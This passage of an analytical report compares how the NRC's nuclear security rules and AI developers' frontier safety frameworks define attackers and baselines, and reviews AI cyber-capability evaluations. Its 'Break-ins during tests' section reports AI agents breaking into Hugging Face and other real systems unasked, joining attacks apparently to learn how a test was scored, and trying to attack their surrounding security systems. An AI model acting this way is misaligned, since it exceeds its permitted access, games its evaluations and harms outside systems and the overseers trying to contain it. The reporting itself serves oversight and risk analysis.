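A pass means the guards stopped the attacker in the NRC's description. If that attacker is too weak, even a perfectly realistic exercise won't reveal the mistake. Shortly before GAO reported, the NRC had approved a partial remedy that let plants that clearly won their first two exercises volunteer for one against a stronger attacker. Such a test could show how much margin a plant has if the description is out of date.

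### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The latest review began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". That October, the Nuclear Energy Institute sent the NRC a letter recommending changes to the design basis threat. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) lists 13 people from the NRC and 16 from the institute, plant operators and other companies at a meeting to discuss the letter. The NRC held further closed meetings on the subject in June, with people cleared to see secret information, and in July, with the industry. The letter is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the industry asked the NRC to assume a weaker attacker or just a more current one.

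The rule changes the NRC proposed in June 2026 refer to the existing design basis threat but alter what plants must do about it. A site would no longer need at least ten armed responders, would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and could, with the commission's approval, rely entirely on local police or other outside forces. The NRC argues that plants would still have to defend against the same threat and that they have mature training programmes. It estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save $45 million to $52 million a year. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists called saving owners money the proposal's "clear objective".

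The proposal would also let plants schedule reviews of their security programmes according to risk, instead of every 24 months as now required. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under Trump's order, so the NRC had not made this proposal final by late October.

One part of the proposal would strengthen security. The rules for moderate quantities of certain nuclear materials date from 1979, and studies after September 2001 found vulnerabilities that the rules did not address. The NRC issued new orders for facilities with larger and smaller quantities. Only non-power reactors held moderate quantities at the time, so the NRC agreed extra measures with each operator and did not change the general rule. Some new reactor designs need fuel in this category, and the NRC now wants to update the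 rule before more sites hold it. The expected increase in sites, more than a change in the attackers, led the NRC to review the 1979 assumptions.

The NRC requires nuclear plants to report drones flying overhead but, so far, not to defend against them. It decided against requiring defenses in 2019 after a two-year review, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* (2019). The reporting requirement dates from 2024, according to the NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security*. Those reports could act as a signpost, but sighting counts are a poor measure of what a hostile operator could do.

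The public design basis threat mentions neither drones nor AI. Lyman argues that military-grade drones and AI-assisted cyber attacks are increasing the danger, though he doesn't estimate by how much. The NRC proposes to cut about 19% of the security controls in its main cyber guidance so plants can concentrate on safety and security rather than general computer hygiene.

The mock attacks are also changing. NRC staff recommended keeping two exercises per inspection and letting plants take a larger part in designing them if they chose. In April 2026 the commissioners went further and decided to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028. Plants will then run their own, and the NRC will observe one, the American Nuclear Society reported. The NRC (2026) said the revised process lets plants use their resources more effectively, while the agency keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios. According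 to Lyman, the industry had proposed self-run exercises before September 2001, and the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests dismissed the idea as "rubber-stamping" whatever companies decided they could afford. From 2028 the companies that pay for the defences will also test them, a conflict of interest that AI developers share when they judge their own models against safety thresholds.

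## AI developers' safety frameworks: which attacker, compared with what

The NRC gives every nuclear plant owner the same description of the attacker, but AI developers write their own. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

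A typical threshold describes a model that could help a certain kind of person do a certain kind of harm. The company assumes that these people can't already do it, and that there are enough of them for the help to matter. It also has to choose a baseline, since the help a model gives depends on what its user already has.

### The attacker in each framework

In the Forum's January 2026 table of its members' cyber thresholds, Amazon describes the attacker as "moderately skilled" and gives the example of a person with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft has four levels and describes the attackers only as "low-skilled", "low-to-medium skilled" or "well-resourced and expert".

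None of the other four companies' own policies specifies an attacker for cyber risks. These policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Company and version | Cyber attacker | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, as of January 2026 | Moderately skilled | Help find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
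| Microsoft, "high" level, as of January 2026 | Low-to-medium skilled | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, "critical" level, as of January 2026 | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | Help the first exploit major vulnerabilities, or the second devise new strategies against hardened targets |
| Google, April 2026 | None named | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
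| Meta, version 2 | None named | Make a very damaging attack much cheaper or quicker, find and exploit serious flaws automatically, or greatly expand fraud |
| OpenAI, "high" level, April 2025 | None named | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No cyber threshold | |

If a company's threshold describes what the model can do and leaves out the person using it, the company can test it directly. It can check whether the model breaks into a simulated network, without recruiting any beginners. The user's skill hardly matters if the model can carry out the whole attack alone. But for some time, many attacks will be joint efforts, and their outcome will depend on what the person can contribute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European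 rules, repeats the description in the table almost word for word but again specifies an attacker, with the help going to "small organizations".

These thresholds also contain an assumption about defenders. A target that counts as "reasonably hardened" in one year may be an easy one two years later, and the Forum notes that companies don't agree on what "best practice" or "state of the art" security means. In the Forum's January table, Meta's first cyber threshold concerned a company network with best-practice protection, such as full patching. In version 2, Meta refers instead to security practices that are "typical" for the kind of network. That makes the target easier, but the attack must now also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss to meet the threshold.

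The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons again specify an attacker. Anthropic describes people with "basic technical backgrounds" and gives undergraduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example. OpenAI describes "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background. Meta refers to "small cells of low or moderate skill actors". Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which describes money and equipment more than skill.

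These descriptions fit different people. A civil engineer fits Anthropic's example but perhaps not OpenAI's definition, and a biochemist with no money could fit Google's description but be far too skilled for OpenAI's. The choice of attacker affects when a model reaches the threshold. A model has to supply more of the skill to get a less skilled person to the same result, so it will usually reach a threshold that refers only to beginners later than one that refers to trained people. By then, it may have been helping trained people for some time.

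The Forum makes a similar criticism of its own members. It says that their cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers, and that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use the models, even though such groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's "critical" level is an exception. The Forum partly excuses the omission because experts may get less immediate value from the tools and may pay more attention to international norms.

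In biology, the companies have given more thought to expert attackers. OpenAI's higher biological threshold concerns a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and Meta has two separate outcomes for high-skilled groups. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes the attacker in more detail than either. It concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and the support of recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes. Without the model, such a team would have to recruit one of "a small number" of world-leading specialists, and a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of that number.

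Assessors rarely put a number on how many people have a skill, as that footnote does. Anthropic cites no evidence for the number, and a reader can't tell whether anybody counted. But a later reviewer could at least ask whether "hundreds" is still right, which they couldn't do with a word like "sophisticated". The wording is also recent. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025 and revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern".

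### Compared with what

Several of the companies state the baseline against which they measure a model's help, and some give a year for it. These baselines are the closest thing in the frameworks to a date for their assumptions about attackers.

| Threshold | Comparison | Does the comparison move? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all misuse thresholds | A world without generative AI | Only as other tools improve |
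| Meta, cyber | The cost and time of an attack without frontier AI | Only as other tools improve |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Only as other tools improve |
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 | No |
| Amazon, cyber | Other publicly available research or tools | Yes |

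OpenAI also uses 2021 when deciding which risks its framework should cover. It asks whether somebody could already cause the harm without frontier AI, using existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021". To judge how much a model speeds up its own research, OpenAI compares its researchers with their 2024 selves. Its cyber threshold gives no year, only "existing bottlenecks", so a reader in 2027 won't know whether that means the bottlenecks of April 2025 or of 2027. The later governance framework keeps the 2021 baseline for biology.

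Anthropic's 2023 baseline applies only to novel weapons. Its threshold for known weapons, the one involving science graduates, requires a model to "significantly help" but has no baseline.

These comparisons can give different answers, although most look alike because few people used generative AI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. For example, a supplier might start selling a kit that lets untrained people do a laboratory step that once took months of practice. Google's comparison group would have the kit too, so any difference between the groups would come from the model. OpenAI's comparison group would not have it, because the kit didn't exist in 2021, so the measured difference could include the kit's help as well as the model's.

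Meta also uses human effort as a benchmark in one of its cyber outcomes, which covers vulnerabilities that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. Meta doesn't say whether those experts may use AI. If they may, the outcome covers fewer vulnerabilities as their tools improve. A flaw that took a month to find in 2024 might take a week in 2026 and no longer count.

An old baseline is also hard to reproduce. A tester in 2026 who wants a comparison group with only 2021's tools must keep its members away from AI models, including the ones inside ordinary search engines, and can't undo what they have already learned from AI. Giving the group whatever is publicly available at the time of the test would be much easier. The Forum suggests roughly this approach. It recommends checking whether a model performs certain steps of an attack "significantly better than other available baseline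 resources", but doesn't specify whether those resources include other companies' models.

### Five steps of 30%

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between a fixed and a moving baseline. Suppose that 10 out of 100 beginners can complete some harmful task with the tools of 2023. Two companies, A and B, then take turns releasing models, and each new model raises the success rate by 30% over the one before.

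| Release | Successes out of 100 | Compared with the previous release | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 tools | 10 | | |
| A's first model | 13 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| B's first model | 17 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| A's second model | 22 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| B's second model | 29 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |
| A's third model | 37 | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |

Suppose both companies have agreed to strengthen their safeguards if a model at least doubles beginners' success rate. A's second model reaches that threshold when compared with the 2023 rate. But no release ever reaches it if each is compared with the best model already on the market, so the companies could keep releasing models until nearly every beginner succeeded without ever having to strengthen their safeguards. Their reports would be misleading when taken together, even though each one was accurate.

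Small steps are also hard to detect. In a trial with 50 people in each group, the first release would produce about six or seven successes against five. Chance could easily explain that gap, so the testers would probably report no statistically significant uplift. A trial comparing A's third model with the 2023 tools would produce about 18 or 19 successes against five, which chance is unlikely to explain.

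The Forum points out that several thresholds in real frameworks depend on undefined words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The frameworks don't contain a figure like "double". Developers therefore have to judge for themselves how much help is acceptable, which makes their findings hard to compare. The Forum suggests that the industry agree on what "significant" means. It leaves open how to count help spread over many people. A model that makes each of a million beginners slightly more capable could lead to more damage than one that greatly helps a single gang, and a threshold about what one person can do won't measure that combined effect.

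Even a figure would not be enough without a baseline. In the table above, "at least double" is precise, but the two companies can still reach opposite conclusions about the same model because their baselines differ.

### What rival models already offer

Companies have a reasonable argument for also looking at the moving comparison. If B's second model is public and poorly guarded, 29 beginners out of 100 can already do the task. If A held back its third model, it would prevent only the rise from 29 to 37 and would lose customers to B. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each have a clause that lets them take this into account.

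Google uses the two comparisons at different stages. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, Google decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few protections, Google reasons that its own release adds little risk. It may accept weaker protection against model theft for similar reasons. Google explains that many safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them.

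OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The clause exists because a rival's unguarded model would limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

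Anthropic changed its position most visibly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, recounts that the first version of the company's policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published on the day of the rewrite, points out that earlier versions had already allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments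 if rivals weren't making similar ones.

If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry's models high, and justifies going ahead partly by what rivals are doing, its policy requires it to publish a comparison with those rivals, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to delay in some cases, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

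The weakness of these clauses is that companies can use them to justify themselves by pointing to each other. In the invented example, A points to B's model and B points to A's. OpenAI's condition slows the decline in safeguards, since OpenAI has to stay more protective than the company it is following, but it could still weaken its safeguards as a careless rival weakens its own. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others are already doing. That promise doesn't stop a release, but it does disclose the total, so a reader would learn about the 37 as well as the 30%.

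### What forces a new look

Most of the frameworks' triggers for reassessment are changes to the model from further training. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. For later versions, it checks whether the model's abilities have changed materially, and repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its real thresholds. The gap must be large enough to cover the progress that models might make before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google says it may test more often or move the alert threshold. It may also move the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the real threshold and the risk remains acceptable.

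Nobody knows how to calculate the right size for the buffer. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the requirement in October 2024. In its public log of policy changes, it said its techniques couldn't make this kind of prediction with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). At the same time, it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Its latest round had finished three days late, and the company had found that the three-month deadline led teams to rush the work of getting a model to show its full abilities.

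Since 2026 Anthropic has published a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and precautions as of a stated "coverage date", at most 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

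| Framework | A new or changed model | A change in the world | The calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | First outside release; material change in ability; alert thresholds | Reasonable grounds to think the framework no longer adequate | Framework review at least once a year |
| Anthropic | Significantly more capable public model; significantly riskier internal model | No separate trigger | Risk report every three to six months |
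| Meta | New model; major update; new tools that materially add to its abilities | Major incident involving the model; other changes that alter the risk assessment | Framework review at least once a year |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Any release that could plausibly reach a new threshold | "Significant new information"; better ways of drawing out a model's abilities | "Periodically" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Material change in ability | Serious incident; incidents elsewhere in the industry; changes in the law | Model reports every six months; framework every 12 months |

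The entries in the third column matter most for assumptions about skill, because a model can become more dangerous without changing. People find better ways to use it and write software that lets it work with other tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on what somebody might eventually get from it. Attackers may also learn, or get hold of something else that supplies the skill they lacked. Anthropic would pick up such a change in its next regular report, which could be up to six months later, and a company that relied on a yearly review could take up to twelve months.

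Companies now also have legal deadlines. GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The EU's rules come with a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes large models such as those behind ChatGPT. To comply with both sets of rules, OpenAI says it intends to reassess its framework at least every 12 months and publish any material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For models that fall under the AI Act, it will update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

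OpenAI says it won't consider an update necessary at the six-monthly check if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. Under the first exception, the old report could stand even after a new free tool gives beginners the one skill the model couldn't teach them. The rule about undermined assumptions should catch this change, but only if somebody at the company notices the tool and connects it with the report.

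That connection is easier to make if the assumption is in writing. The Forum wants companies to record the skills and resources an attack requires, the weaknesses they are considering, and what they think attackers intend. It also suggests identifying the steps where attackers now get stuck and linking each threat to particular tests. A company that had written "beginners get stuck at this step" would know to look out for new tools that help with that step.

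Google has published one assumption that can be checked. For models that reach its chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threshold, it recommends protection against theft based on RAND's security level 2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Part of its reasoning is that the low-to-medium-resourced people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal it. This could stop being true in at least two ways. Those people could use an AI model to hack better than they could unaided, or they could get the stolen model from a more skilled thief. Google reviews its framework yearly, so it has a date by which to consider both, but it hasn't named either as a trigger.

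OpenAI promises to document why it accepts a remaining risk, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons might no longer hold. Such conditions are signposts in the sense of Dewar's assumption-based planning. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security. Outsiders can't check whether the hidden assumptions are still true, as with the secret part of the NRC's design basis threat.

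In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, then 16 months old. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two developments as background. The company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the "critical" cyber threshold, as the company confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a critical level. It concluded on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level, and 11 days later it was still only planning the update. The announcement was mostly about monitoring, alignment and security during training, and didn't mention the 2021 baseline or how skilled an attacker OpenAI now assumes.

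## Hacking competitions as a measure of attacker skill

In a capture the flag (CTF) exercise, a player attacks a deliberately vulnerable program or server and proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. Universities, security companies and clubs hold CTF competitions, and teachers use them to teach security and test what students have learned. AI developers and government testers now give the same tasks to models. A computer can mark the answers, and because people have usually attempted the tasks already, testers can compare a model with humans of roughly known skill.

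Capture-the-flag (CTF) scores measure one kind of hacking skill, and testers have repeated the tests often enough to show a trend. The scores don't show how many people could carry out an attack. But an assessor who wrote in 2024 that an attack needed a trained professional can at least check whether an AI model now completes the tasks set for professionals.

### From contest times to skill levels

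*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. To measure difficulty without relying on opinion, it uses the time the first human team took to solve each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

The model works inside a virtual computer. It runs a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, repeating this until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. It scores 1 if the answer is the right flag and 0 otherwise. Many tasks were too hard for the models of the time, so the researchers also divided each one into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, and gave partial credit.

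In the 2024 tests, four of the eight models solved tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes. No model solved a longer task without the smaller questions as a guide. The hardest task had taken people about 25 hours. Most attempts at tasks of 11 minutes or less succeeded, so the human times predicted fairly well which tasks the models would find difficult.

The 11 minutes is only the fastest team's time in a competition, and a professional working alone might need much longer. Anthropic makes this point in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document it published with that model in February 2026, and grades tasks by a different method. So do OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

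| Tester | How it grades a task | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Time taken by the first human team to solve it | 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes |
| Anthropic | Difficulty score from 0 to 10, with very rough times for one person | Easy (under 1.5 hours), medium (1.5 to 4 hours), hard (over 4 hours), expert |
| OpenAI | Judgement of an in-house expert | High school, collegiate, professional |
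| AISI | Experience a human would need | Include apprentice and expert, the second typically needing over 10 years' practice |

One tester defines "expert" as having a decade of experience, and another as a score of at least 9 out of 10. A threat model that mentions "expert-level" hacking is hard to check later unless it also specifies the scale.

On AISI's scale, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of the trends report. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a security blog's summary of AISI's results.

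### Eighteen months to saturation

Zhang and colleagues meant Cybench to stay relevant for years, but Anthropic declared it saturated 18 months after its release, meaning scores had become too high to separate stronger models from weaker ones. The earlier scores here come from TakeOverBench, a website that tracks tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

| Model | Date | Score on Cybench |
|---|---|---|
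| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% (TakeOverBench) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 38% (TakeOverBench) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% (TakeOverBench), 60% (Anthropic) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 79% (Anthropic) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% (Anthropic) |

Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 tasks, and its figures are average success rates for a single attempt. Opus 4.6 solved every task when allowed 30 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task in a slightly smaller set on every attempt.

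Sonnet 4.5 has two scores because the result depends partly on the set-up, including which tasks the tester runs and what software connects the model to the virtual computer. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that two of their alternative set-ups helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hurt GPT-4o. Scores from different testers are therefore only roughly comparable, but a five-point gap is small compared with a rise from 38% to 93% in nine months.

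Published solutions are a more serious problem. A model trained on the answer to a task may reproduce it, which an attacker facing an unfamiliar system could not do. Zhang and colleagues chose recent tasks to reduce this risk, and competition organisers had released nearly half of them after the training cutoffs of seven of the eight models. But the tasks are public, and the researchers wrote a solution script for each, so any later model's training data may include the answers.

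OpenAI had the same problem with Astra, a model it suspected had reached its "critical" cyber threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have been trained on the answers, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 newer serious flaws, made public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorized.

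A low score on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks is stronger evidence about a model's ability to attack than a high one. A model that can't exploit a planted flaw in a small program is unlikely to run a serious attack alone, so Anthropic has used some of these tasks to rule out danger, though this stops working once every new model passes them. Passing shows only that a model can do the separate parts of an attack. OpenAI notes that CTFs follow paths laid out in advance and don't test whether a model can plan a campaign, deceive people or adapt to an opponent.

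### How fast the scale is moving

AISI also measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of small, self-contained hacking problems, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

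In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, an adviser at the security firm Huntress said that AISI thought AI's offensive cyber abilities were doubling every four months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. It also gives a four-month figure, but AISI calculated that from METR's results on software engineering tasks, with Mythos Preview included.

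Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

Dividing 12 by the doubling time in months gives the number of doublings in a year, and 2 raised to that power gives the year's growth factor. AISI's February figure gives about 2.6 doublings a year, or a factor of 5.9. A four-month doubling time would give three doublings, or a factor of eight.

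| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, as calculated by AISI | 4 months | 8 times |

A company that reviews its safety framework once a year could therefore find that models complete tasks about six times as long as those they completed at the last review. If it reviewed the framework every six months, the tasks would be about 2.4 times as long.

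The trend estimates went out of date quickly. An assessor who chose a yearly review in November 2025, expecting task length to grow 2.8 times between reviews, would have had to double that expectation three months later. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted, and AISI didn't know whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. An organisation that bases its review interval on a growth rate should therefore also record when that rate was estimated.

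AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable but understates what models can do. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. The task set therefore can't measure how much longer a task the model could complete. AISI also has few human timings for these six tasks. The earlier trend is more robust, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

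Task length doesn't measure the number of attackers or victims, so models that can handle tasks six times as long won't necessarily lead to six times as many successful attacks. Some attacks may suddenly become possible when a model can complete the last difficult step, and others may depend on something other than hacking skill.

### Whole networks, but no defenders

CTF tasks mostly test one skill at a time, while a cyber range, a simulated computer network, requires the model to combine many. AISI has two ranges. "The Last Ones" is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

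Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 (The Decoder). AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. A rule requiring a new assessment only when a company announced a new model would not have triggered one for this improvement.

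A model's result on a cyber range also depends on the tester's budget. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, giving each different amounts of computing. Each tenfold increase in computing added a similar amount of progress, with no observed point at which the gains stopped. An attacker with more to spend could therefore get further with the same model.

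Some people thought the response to Mythos Preview was exaggerated. They argued that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber tests, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI. AISI's results partly support this, since GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but it doesn't justify relaxing an assumption about attackers, because two companies then had models that could complete it.

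The strongest objection to these results is that nobody was defending the networks. AISI's ranges are also small, and the model begins with access to the network. OpenAI acknowledges that its own range has no security team watching for the intruder and less clutter than a real company's network. GPT-5.3-Codex at first completed a scenario that required it to avoid detection by using a secret that the testers had accidentally left exposed. It failed the scenario after they fixed the mistake.

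### Two thresholds in seven months

OpenAI uses three kinds of test to judge whether a model may have "high" cyber capability: professional-level CTFs, CVE-Bench (a public set of real flaws in web applications), and its own cyber range. If a model reaches a set score on all three, OpenAI has to apply stronger safeguards unless other evidence rules out high capability.

In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still below "high" but expected a model to reach that level soon. GPT-5.3-Codex reached all three scores in February 2026. OpenAI said it had no definitive proof that the model met the definition of "high", but treated it as "high" because it could no longer rule this out.

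The CTF tasks contributed little to the change. GPT-5.3-Codex scored the same on them as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and only slightly better on CVE-Bench, at 90% compared with 87%. On the range, it passed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. A pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so these figures describe what the model could do at its best.

Irregular, an outside tester, got more mixed results. Its *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.3-Codex was strong on well-defined tasks but completed none of the firm's longer scenarios, which require planning and recovery from mistakes. Irregular thought that moderately skilled operators would benefit most. This is more useful for a threat model than a pass rate because it identifies who gains, although Irregular assessed the model's performance and did not report a trial with such operators.

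Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the next level, "critical", for Astra.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber classification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below "high" |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as "high" as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | "Critical" not ruled out |
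| 1 September 2026 | Astra | "Critical" |

The final decision drew on expert testing as well as automated tests. Experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

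OpenAI released Astra and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later, and restricted access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The threshold isn't defined by type of attacker, so an assessor can't work out from the classification how many more people could now mount an attack.

### Break-ins during tests

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra did not take part. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack and reported that August that about 700 agents had joined it, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

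OpenAI had rated Sol "high", one level below "critical", the top of the scale. Sol had helped break into a real company, which is better evidence about real attacks than another success on an undefended range and partly answers the objection about missing defenders.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence of what an ordinary criminal could do. Hundreds of agents worked together on OpenAI's equipment, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Most beginners wouldn't have that much computing power or a version of the model without those safeguards. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident concerned control of the models as well as the skill they could give a person.

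Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

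The incidents led OpenAI and Anthropic to reconsider their assessments. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its test systems. It also built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its public safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Anthropic cited the incidents in a later system card when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Both responses mainly addressed what models might do by themselves.

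### What beginners managed

A beginner's success rate with a model can differ from the model's score on a test without human help, because the beginner has to set the model up, give it a useful instruction and notice when it is stuck. But a model that needs almost no help could make the user's skill irrelevant. Researchers at RAND tested both situations a few months apart.

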